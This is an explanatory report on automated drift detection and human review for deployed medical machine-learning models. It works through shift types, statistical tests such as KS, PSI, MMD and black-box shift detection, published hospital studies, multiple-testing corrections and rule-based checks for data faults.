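# Automated drift detection and human review as safeguards for deployed models

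## How deployed models fail and who might notice

Automated drift detection and human review are two ways to find out that a deployed machine-learning model no longer works as well as it did when it was approved. Drift detection software compares the model's recent inputs, outputs or errors with an earlier reference. In human review, people check the outputs, either one at a time before acting on them or in samples afterwards. How to divide the work between the two is unsettled in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, asked for public comment on the question on 30 September 2025, according to Newberger (2025) in *Request for Comments*. In question 2b of its *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA asks respondents how they balance "human expert review and automated monitoring approaches", and what the pros and cons of each are in practice. The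 comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

The FDA asked because developers test many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which give a baseline but do not predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI after deployment, describes the usual test data as held-out records from the same source as the training data, records from a later period in the same health system, or records from another institution. Each gives a fair estimate of performance under conditions like those of the test, but workflows, documentation habits, software settings and care pathways keep changing once the model is in routine use. Many products are now in this position. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices*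 (2025), a reply to the FDA's request, puts the number of FDA-approved AI devices above 1,240, most of them approved in the previous three years.

### An invented chest X-ray model

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 200 chest X-rays a day, 20 of which show disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased X-rays that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy X-rays that it leaves unflagged. Both start at 90%, so each day the model misses 2 of the 20 diseased X-rays and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 healthy ones. If a fault then cuts sensitivity to 80% without changing specificity, the model misses 4 diseased X-rays a day instead of 2.

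Very little else changes. The daily number of flags falls from 36 to 34, and the overall error rate rises from 10% to 11%. A radiologist reviewing the flagged films would find about 16 real cases a day instead of about 18, and chance alone causes bigger differences than that from one day to the next.

### Kinds of shift, and data faults

Write X for a model's inputs (the film, the patient's age, a blood result) and Y for the true outcome (disease or no disease). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination, and it factors in two ways:

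P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

A distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the input, and P(X | Y) describes what cases with a given outcome look like. Statisticians name the kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, so any given input still implies the same chance of disease. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists different scanners and acquisition protocols as a common cause, along with patient populations that change over time. It can be hard to tell whether a change in the patient mix caused a model to fail. In *The silent trial*, an older study, a kidney-imaging model performed much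 worse when researchers tried it on new patients. These patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61 in the training data), more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%), and their images looked different even after identical preprocessing. Adding age and side as inputs improved the model only slightly, so those two differences were probably not the main cause.

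In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Flu is the standard example, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use it: more patients have flu in winter, but a patient with flu looks much the same in any month. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the reason why this assumption suits diagnosis, which is that diseases cause symptoms and not the other way round. Sensitivity and specificity survive a label shift, because each is a rate within one class of patients and the classes themselves look as they did. The daily counts do change. Here is the X-ray model in ordinary times, after the fault, and in a winter when disease is twice as common and the model is in perfect order:

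| Situation | Diseased films | Caught | Missed | Healthy films flagged | All flags | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 20 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 18 | 34 | 11% |
| Disease twice as common | 40 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 52 | 10% |

A hospital that counted only missed cases could not tell the bad winter from the broken model.

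In concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same input implies a different probability of disease. A change in prevalence usually alters P(Y | X) as well. In the table, half of all flagged films show disease on an ordinary day and 69% do in the bad winter. The term is most useful for changes that prevalence cannot explain. COVID-19 caused such a change at a US hospital that used a sepsis alert. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but during the pandemic many feverish patients had a virus instead. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to take the algorithm out of service.

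Real shifts rarely fit a single type. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions behind both covariate shift and label shift. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* gives an example from an earlier system. Its F1 score, which combines the share of diseased films caught with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at a hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the films at the hospital.

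If sensitivity and specificity had both been about 84% throughout, the change in the mix of films alone would have lowered F1 from 0.83 to about 0.74, roughly half of the fall. This is only an illustration, since the two rates may well have differed. The rest of the fall could have come from different scanners, from clinical information that the hospital's radiologists had and the model lacked, or from rare findings. Many of the missed films showed rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

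A data fault is an error in recording, converting or delivering the inputs. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes laboratory results that arrive in different units, sometimes with the wrong unit on the label, and hospitals that use different codes for clinically equivalent tests. A statistical test may be unable to distinguish these problems from a change in the patients, even though the model is receiving a different variable under the old name. The paper also reports that a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, scored worse in a new dataset at least partly because that dataset defined the outcome, sepsis, more carefully.

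Dolin and colleagues classify missing results and changed units as covariate shift, which is correct in terms of probability because P(X) has changed. But the patients are the same, and the remedy is to repair the data feed. Retraining the model on data with the wrong units would teach it the error.

### When a shift does harm

Many shifts in the data do not harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct two examples. In one, inputs that were spread evenly across a space become concentrated in one corner, but the boundary between the classes stays the same, so a model that has learned the boundary still works. In the other, one class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%, but the classes form two well-separated clusters, and a line midway between them misclassifies about 2% of each class whatever the mix. A monitor that reacted to any change would raise an alarm in both cases. They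 propose warning only when the model's expected loss, or risk, has risen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) takes the same approach and treats the distribution of errors as what to monitor.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give a current version of the criterion. Let R₀ be the risk under the original conditions and R₁, R₂ and so on the risk in each period after deployment. The running risk after t periods is their average,

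R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

and a harmful shift has occurred once R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The formula does not define loss, and in the X-ray case the definition determines whether the fault counts as harmful. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the fault counts as harmless if all errors are weighted equally, because the risk rises only from 10% to 11%. But the risk rises from 10% to 20%, well over the tolerance, if it is measured as the share of diseased films that the model misses.

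Clinicians and regulators consider more kinds of harm than an error rate measures. The fullest recent treatment, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The group judges drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact. Velocity distinguishes a slow demographic change over five or ten years from a break that appears within days or weeks, such as one caused by a new guideline or a new machine. Magnitude has no single unit. It might be a fall in a performance score, worse calibration (the match between predicted and actual probabilities), or the number of patients whose care would differ. Impact covers clinical harm first, but also legal duties, data protection, unequal effects on protected groups,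 and workload.

The group wants manufacturers to set two thresholds in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action, and to interpret them in context, because a seemingly large change in performance may not matter clinically and a small one can have serious consequences. Screening can often tolerate some extra false positives, but in triage even a small rise in missed cases may be dangerous. Rotalinti and colleagues also describe a problem that error rates would not reveal. If doctors treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk, a covariate shift can change how many patients qualify for treatment even when the model ranks them as well as before.

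The review's most vivid example is a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images. The AI model reading them stayed the same, but the share of women recalled for further tests tripled. That change was abrupt and hard to overlook. The X-ray fault is also abrupt, but it lowers overall accuracy by only one point while causing about sixty additional missed cases a month. Whether a hospital acts will depend on which of those figures it looks at. The review has no numbers to settle such a case and leaves thresholds to each clinical setting. Its recommendations are expert consensus rather than a tested procedure. According to the review, nobody yet has a good way to work out how much each kind of drift contributed to the damage when several occur together.

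### Four safeguards

A distribution test checks statistically whether recent inputs or outputs differ from a reference set. It needs no labels (a label is the confirmed correct answer for a case), so it can run on the day the data arrive. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, used label-free monitoring and detected shifts due to demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory assays. A distribution test alone cannot show whether a shift is harmful, and an alarm is false if performance has not worsened. The test also detects nothing if the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same, because the model's inputs and outputs still look normal.

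Performance monitoring tracks the error rate over time and so addresses harm directly. It needs labels, or an estimate that stands in for them, and in medicine labels are often expensive or late. Late labels lengthen the detection delay, which is the time or number of cases between the start of a fault and the alarm. Average performance can also hold steady while the model gets worse for one group of patients. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of performance. They argue that current practice falls well short of this because clinicians evaluate deployed models by hand and sporadically, and may notice a decline only after patients have been harmed.

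In case review, a person checks an individual output before anyone acts on it. This can correct one decision, whereas monitoring can prompt the model's owner to withdraw, recalibrate or retrain the whole model (changes that an FDA-authorized predetermined change control plan can cover in advance). On the first day of a fault, before any monitoring statistic has changed, a radiologist who reads films independently can catch a case the model missed. But one such catch is little evidence of whether misses have doubled. If the radiologist sees only flagged films, no one reviews the four missed cases a day. Even a reviewer who sees every film may defer to the model's answer, a tendency called automation bias.

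In an audit, people re-examine a sample of past cases to find out how often the model was wrong. If the sample includes unflagged films, an audit can uncover misses that a review of flagged films cannot. These misses are rare, and 100 unflagged films would contain about one before the X-ray fault and between two and three after it. Clinical laboratories already do this sort of checking, as the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) described in its reply to the FDA. Laboratories run control specimens at least daily against preset limits, and they also test blinded specimens and send the results to an outside body for scoring. ADLM suggests a similar external scheme for AI tools, particularly those that adapt over time or would cost too much to check regularly against patient outcomes.

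There is no agreement on who should monitor deployed models. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors. It argues that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell, and that hospitals struggle to find flaws in a model whose workings they cannot inspect. It also says that some hospitals, particularly rural and safety-net ones, may not have the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many of these have not deployed AI tools for that reason.

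## Statistical tests on inputs and outputs

Distribution tests come down to one inequality, which Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI degrades:

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

P_ref is the distribution of some reference data, P_cur is the distribution of recent data, δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is a threshold. For the hospital with 200 chest X-rays a day, a test could run like this:

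1. Take a reference set, such as 4,000 films from the months when the hospital validated the model.
2. Take a recent window, such as the last 4,000 films, which is 20 days of work.
3. Reduce each film to one or more numbers, such as the patient's age, the average brightness of the image, or the model's predicted probability of disease.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of numbers.
5. Compare the distance with a threshold. This can be a fixed cut-off, or it can come from a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.
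6. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold. Then move the window forward and repeat.

The tests depend heavily on the choice of reference set and window. A long window delays the alarm because, one day after a fault begins, only 5% of the films in a 20-day window come from after the fault. A short window contains too few films to reveal subtle changes. A reference set collected in summer may trigger an alarm every winter. Some monitors also move the reference set forward to keep it up to date, but then a slow drift may never produce a difference large enough to detect.

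### Three distances

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one numerical variable at a time. Let F(z) be the share of cases with a value of z or less. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

Suppose the share of a hospital's X-ray patients who are under 35 rises from 6% to 10.7%, a gap of 4.7 percentage points at age 35. With n cases in each set, the threshold for a test at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 3.0 points for 4,000 cases and 8.6 points for 500. The same change would almost always trigger an alarm with 4,000 cases but rarely with 500. For categories such as sex or ward, the usual test is chi-squared, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over a table of counts.

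The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring, where lenders check whether today's applicants still resemble the earlier ones. It sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the reference share of band j and pⱼ is the recent share. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, points out that this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another, added up in both directions. With the rise in young patients, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

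| Age band | Reference share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent / reference) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 0.060 | 0.107 | +0.047 | +0.578 | 0.0272 |
| 35 to 64 | 0.320 | 0.304 | −0.016 | −0.051 | 0.0008 |
| 65 and over | 0.620 | 0.589 | −0.031 | −0.051 | 0.0016 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.0296** |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes the usual rule of thumb, due to Lewis, that a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change in the population and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates substantial change. *Metric Hub* puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. By either rule, a PSI of 0.03 is negligible, although the share of young patients has nearly doubled.

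The rule also ignores sample size. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* explains, Yurdakul and Naranjo showed that a rescaled PSI follows a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed, and they argue for using that distribution's critical values instead. The scaling factor is nm/(n + m) for samples of n and m cases. With three bands and 4,000 cases in each sample, the 5% critical value is a PSI of 0.003, a tenth of the value in the table. With ten bands and only 100 cases in each sample, the average PSI is about 0.18 even if the population is stable. So the fixed cut-offs miss real changes in large samples and raise alarms over noise in small ones. Their advantage is that they depend only on the size of the change. A p-value also depends on sample size, and with enough data any trivial difference becomes significant. The PSI is also infinite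 if a band has cases in one sample and none in the other, in which case the analyst has to merge bands.

Neither the KS statistic nor the PSI handles hundreds of variables jointly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does. It starts from a similarity score k(a, b) between two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of shift detectors, use k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), with σ set to the median distance between cases. The squared statistic is:

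MMD² = (mean k within the reference set) + (mean k within the recent window) − 2 × (mean k between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, a recent case resembles a reference case as much as it resembles another recent case, and the terms roughly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set but 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10. To judge whether 0.10 is large, the software pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a statistic at least as high as the original. The test takes a lot of computing because two sets of 4,000 cases contain about 32 million pairs, so Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests only up to 1,000 recent images.

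### Black box shift detection

An X-ray image has tens of thousands of pixels, and tests based on distance measures lose power as the number of dimensions grows. The deployed model already condenses each image into a few numbers, its predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed testing these predictions instead of the pixels. The method, black box shift detection (BBSD), requires only the model's outputs.

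They proved that it works under label shift. Write π for the share of films that show disease. With the X-ray model's sensitivity and specificity at 90%, the share of films it flags is:

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

At the ordinary prevalence of 10% the model flags 18% of films, and in the bad winter, at 20%, it flags 26%. Because the slope of 0.8 is not zero, the flagged share changes if and only if prevalence changes. The hospital can also solve the equation for prevalence and estimate it without any labels: (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.20. The general version replaces the slope with the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class, which must be invertible. The method works even with a biased or inaccurate model, as long as the model's answers carry some information about the truth.

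All this assumes that diseased films still look as they did. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the flagged share falls from 18% to 17%, and the same formula gives a prevalence of 8.75%, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that disease had become slightly less common. Even if the 18% baseline is well established, a test at the 5% level needs about 11,400 films, or 57 days' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. By then the model would have missed about 114 additional cases. Prevalence would also have to stay constant over that period.

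A test on the predicted probabilities works better than one on yes-or-no flags. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in two standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, and everyday objects and animals) with changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing part of a class. KS tests on the predicted probabilities were the best method overall. They detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000, while a chi-squared test on the predicted classes detected 22%, 40% and 57%. Detection rates also varied greatly with the type of shift. When the researchers removed part of one class, which is a label shift, the KS tests detected it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

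### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Those results came from toy images and artificial damage. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used a natural experiment instead. It drew on 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 78,542 adults between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The team fine-tuned a classifier for 14 findings on 10,000 of the hospitals' images, then compared four ways of monitoring it. One tracked the classifier's performance. The other three applied MMD tests to different summaries of each image: 512 numbers from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images), the classifier's 14 output probabilities, or both together.

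To study the pandemic, the researchers compared two samples of 500 images, each from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the periods, and moved both periods forward through time. Performance stayed nearly flat when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The combined test detected one shift at the start of the first wave and another at its end, both after a delay. Some delay is inevitable when the recent sample comes from 30 days of images, and when volumes fell early in the pandemic, the researchers had to widen the periods to find 500.

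They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen film with a finding a higher score than one without it, averaged over the 14 findings. This measure is forgiving because it does not respond to prevalence, and a decline in one finding shifts the average by only a fourteenth as much. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites in a later experiment, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more but were noisy. The pandemic could also have affected the labels, which came from software that reads radiologists' reports. A flat AUROC is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model was unharmed, though nothing in the study shows harm.

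Kore and colleagues also created shifts on purpose by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one group of patients. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for inpatients or for patients over 65. Part of the difference comes from how common each group already was. Young patients made up 6% of the total and patients over 65 made up 62%, the same age mix as in the PSI table above, where the recent column shows the effect of a 5% replacement. Replacing 5% of the sample adds 4.7 points to the share of young patients but only 1.9 points to the share of patients over 65, because most of the images removed were already of older patients. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because inpatients, at 57% of the total, were easier to detect than outpatients, at 19%. Kore and colleagues say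 they do not know why.

Sample size mattered just as much. With samples of 500 images, adding male patients never brought the p-value below 0.1, however many were added. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once men replaced 40% of the sample. In the pandemic test, 500 images were enough because the shift was more visible. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000, and a small clinic might need months.

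An image test is an indirect way to detect a rise in the share of male patients. If half the patients were men before, replacing 40% of cases with male patients would raise the share to 70%, and a chi-squared test on the sex field in the records would easily detect that with 500 cases. CheXstray, a monitoring framework that Guan and colleagues describe, tests such fields alongside image features and model outputs. Image tests are more useful for changes that the record fields don't capture.

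Whether the COVID-19 alarm was a success depends on the monitor's purpose. Measured performance had not worsened, so the alarm may well have been false. Kore and colleagues count it as a success because they want hospitals to use drift detection to decide when to pay for fresh labels and re-evaluate the model. They also point out that a shift can invalidate performance monitoring. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once its patient mix. The measured error rate is about 9%. If the mix reverses and the hospital keeps its sampling plan, the measured rate will stay at about 9% while the true rate rises to about 19%. This seems the strongest reason to monitor inputs even where labels are available.

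### Retinal images and hospital records

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried another kind of test on 130,486 retinal photographs. They trained a second neural network to tell reference images from recent ones. If it does better than guessing on images held back from its training, the two sets differ. With 500 images from each set for training and 500 for testing, this method always detected a recent set made up entirely of lower-quality images, or entirely of images from patients with other eye diseases. It needed 30,000 training images to detect an all-female set 79% of the time, and KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs did not detect that shift. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%.

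These detection rates are far higher than Kore's, but the shifts were total, whereas Kore replaced at most half of the sample. The diagnostic model's sensitivity to disease that warranted referral was 0.66 for both women and men, so the shift in sex, which was the hardest to detect, would have done little damage. Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. Among the ethnic shifts, the tests easily detected those towards minority groups and were least able to detect the one towards Latin American patients, who were already the majority.

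*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a Toronto study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, tested drift detection on hospital records. Their model used 91 inputs, mostly laboratory results, imaging reports and administrative details, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They tried several detectors on synthetic shifts and chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), applied to the model's outputs.

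The detector responded to patients under 65, to admissions from nursing homes and other acute-care hospitals, and to changes in how often doctors at one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). The paper gives contradictory dates for those two changes. The detector did not respond to a different mix of men and women, or to an upgrade at two hospitals of the test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years also showed no shift, because averaging over months had diluted it, but a 14-day rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

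The researchers checked whether the detected shifts harmed performance, and found lower scores on at least one overall measure. The harm was uneven, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood-test ordering. The detector did not flag a shift in sex, which was probably correct, since the model performed equally well for men and women. For the pandemic, Subasri and colleagues report that retraining whenever the detector signalled a shift improved the AUROC by 0.44 over leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 or lower, when guessing scores 0.5 and the model's scores across the disease groups they describe were between 0.75 and 0.87. Retraining may still have helped, but the size of the improvement needs confirmation.

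### The 2026 FAMOS study

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that is closer to practice. The researchers installed a commercial monitoring platform at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK and ran past chest X-rays through it, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. Two commercial AI products read the X-rays. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which sells the platform. The software processed images inside each hospital and shared only summary results, which appeared on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived.

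To check inputs, the platform condensed each image into 27 numbers and measured how far it lay from the average of the set. It marked 78 of the 898 images at the first site (8.7%) as outliers. This share is mostly a result of the threshold, which the researchers set slightly above the value that a tenth of the images would exceed, so it was bound to fall just under 10%. The more useful finding is that most of the outliers had real quality problems, such as poor positioning. The researchers give a figure of 90%, although their breakdown covers 66 images instead of 78.

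To check outputs, the platform kept a running total for each finding on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The total rises when the AI product reports the finding more often than expected from the patients' age and sex, and it triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit. Separate charts were used to detect a doubling and a halving of the odds. Most findings were stable. Four charts signalled, three for one product and one for the other. The researchers had set each chart's chance of a false signal at 5% and did not adjust for running many charts. At that rate, eighty charts would produce four signals on average even if nothing were wrong.

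The platform also tracked how often eight human readers accepted the AI's report over ten sessions. Agreement was steady at one site, but at the other the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session. The rise could reflect automation bias, or the readers could have learned when the AI is right. The study had no confirmed diagnoses to distinguish these explanations. Luis and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility, and they did not introduce a known fault that would have let them measure a detection rate. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the second site's input and output data expired before anyone extracted them.

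### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That is tolerable for one test, but a hospital that tests 50 independent features every day should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms. The chance of a day without any false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. For 50 features each test then runs at 0.001. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% on a given day, which still means about 18 a year. To limit it to 5% over a whole year, the hospital must divide by 50 × 365. The cost is lower sensitivity. Consider a shift in one feature that a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time:

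| Correction | Level of each test | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting the shift that day | Cases needed to get back to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 2.5 a day | 80% | 1× |
| For 50 features | 0.001 | 1 every 20 days | 31% | 2.2× |
| For 50 features and 365 days | 0.0000027 | 1 every 20 years | 3% | 3.9× |

Using more cases per test requires a longer window, which delays detection. These figures assume independent tests, but real features are often correlated, as age is with many laboratory results. Correlation does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in clusters and makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. Koch and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of their KS tests to this strictness. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that many corrected KS tests did about as well as a single MMD test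 on all dimensions at once. Running fewer tests helps more than any correction. BBSD on 14 probabilities involves far fewer comparisons than testing every input, and Subasri and colleagues ran a single MMD test a day. Their 14-day windows overlapped by 13 days, so one unusual fortnight could set off a series of alarms.

Corrected tests still raise alarms about shifts that are real but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found such a shift in the digit collection, which thousands of researchers had treated as randomly divided into training and test images. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Larger samples make such alarms more frequent. To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the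 recent cases that look least like the reference set and scoring the model on those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases, though a person still has to supply them.

### Why pure concept drift is invisible

The most serious limit of the methods in this section is that none of them can detect a change in P(Y | X) when P(X) stays the same, whatever the sample size. This holds for tests on the inputs and for tests on the outputs of a fixed model.

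The proof is short. Let R be the reference data, X₁, …, Xₘ the recent inputs, and f the model. A monitor without recent labels can use only R, the inputs and the outputs f(X₁), …, f(Xₘ). Since f is fixed, the inputs determine the outputs, so the whole alarm rule is some function g(R, X₁, …, Xₘ) that equals 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. By assumption the inputs have the same distribution with the drift as without it. A function of quantities with the same distribution has the same distribution, and therefore

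Pr(alarm | drift) = Pr(g(R, X₁, …, Xₘ) = 1) = Pr(alarm | no drift)

If drift changes the relationship between inputs and labels but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, a test on the inputs at the 5% level will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, as it did before the drift. More data or a better distance measure makes no difference, because the same is true for any function of the inputs. This includes confidence scores, image features and estimates of accuracy calculated from unlabelled data.

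A hypothetical sepsis model flags every patient with a fever. Each week 300 of 1,000 patients have a fever, and 240 of those 300 have sepsis. Then a virus displaces the bacterial infections, and only 60 of the 300 have sepsis. The model still flags 300 patients a week, and every input looks the same as before, but the share of correct flags has fallen from 80% to 20%.

Lipton and colleagues point out that detecting and correcting a shift from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. BBSD avoids the problem by assuming that P(X | Y) stays fixed, so that a change in prevalence must also change the distribution of inputs. In the real sepsis case during COVID-19, the number of alerts also rose, so an output test could have detected a change, but the rise alone could equally have meant more sepsis. Guan and colleagues give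 a closer example of a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, a new clinical guideline that assigns a different diagnosis to patients with the same features. The patients themselves don't change when the guideline takes effect, so a hospital can learn that its model is now wrong only from new labels or from someone who has read the guideline.

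## Checks for data faults, equipment changes and altered models

Concept drift can leave every input looking normal, but a data fault usually leaves some trace in the record. Software can look for that trace with rules that the hospital writes before the model goes live. Most of these rules examine one record at a time, so they need neither labels nor a window of recent cases. Each covers a narrow kind of fault:

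| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field format | Text in a number field, an unknown test code, an unexpected unit label | A wrong number in the right format |
| Permitted range | Impossible or very unlikely values, including many unit errors | A wrong value that is plausible |
| Missing values | A feed that has stopped, a failed lookup in another table | A value that is present but wrong |
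| Agreement between fields | Contradictions, such as a discharge dated before the admission | An error that alters both fields in the same way |
| Replay of a fixed test set | A changed model, threshold or processing step | Any fault in the live data |

For the last check, the hospital stores a set of cases with the model's original outputs and runs the same cases again from time to time. Because the inputs are the same, a different output means that the software has changed.

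### A glucose feed that changes units

Suppose a US hospital's model uses blood glucose in mg/dL. It receives 200 results a day, with a median of 120, an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 50. The laboratory feed then switches to mmol/L, which divides every value by about 18, so a reading of 120 arrives as 6.7. If the unit label changes too, a format check stops the first record. If the label still reads mg/dL, the fault can be detected only from the values themselves.

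A range check that accepts 20 to 1,000 mg/dL rejects 6.7 and every other converted value that started below 360. With a lower limit of zero, it would reject none of them. Converted values that started at 360 or more pass the 20 to 1,000 check, and these are the dangerous ones. A glucose of 450 arrives as 25, so the model receives a very low value for a patient whose glucose is very high. Comparing each result with the patient's previous one would catch most of these errors.

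Now suppose that only one ward switches, and that it supplies 5% of the records, or 10 a day. The checks then differ much more:

| Check | All wards switch | One ward switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range check, 20 to 1,000 mg/dL | First record | First record from that ward |
| KS test, 4,000 recent values | First day | After about 12 days |
| KS test, 500 recent values | First day | Probably never |
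| KS test run separately for each ward | First day | First day |
| Reviewer who sees the glucose value in 10 cases a day | First case | After 20 cases on average, or 2 days |

The range check does not depend on how many other records are sound, but the KS test does. With 4,000 values in each set, the KS test raises an alarm when the gap reaches 3.0 percentage points. The ward's records widen the gap by a quarter of a point a day, so the model has used about 120 wrong values by then. With 500 values in each set, the threshold is 8.6 points and the test raises no alarm, because the gap never exceeds 5. A dashboard of average glucose would be little help either, since the average falls only from 130 to 124, within its ordinary daily variation.

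A doctor who sees "glucose 6.7 mg/dL" next to the model's output should know at once that the number is wrong. If the screen leaves out the unit, the doctor could miss the error, because 6.7 is an unremarkable reading in mmol/L. A reviewer who sees only the risk score has to notice that the score doesn't fit the case, as staff at a US child-welfare hotline had to do when a fault miscalculated their scores.

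### Empty fields filled with normal values

An empty field is worse if the software fills it without flagging it. Suppose the same ward's feed stops, and the software enters the hospital's median, 120, for each missing result. The value has the right format, lies within the permitted range and looks normal to a doctor, so the patient with a glucose of 450 now looks healthy. The KS test does worse than before. Half of all patients were already below 120 and half above it, so the gap peaks at 2.5 points, which is too small for even the 4,000-value test to detect.

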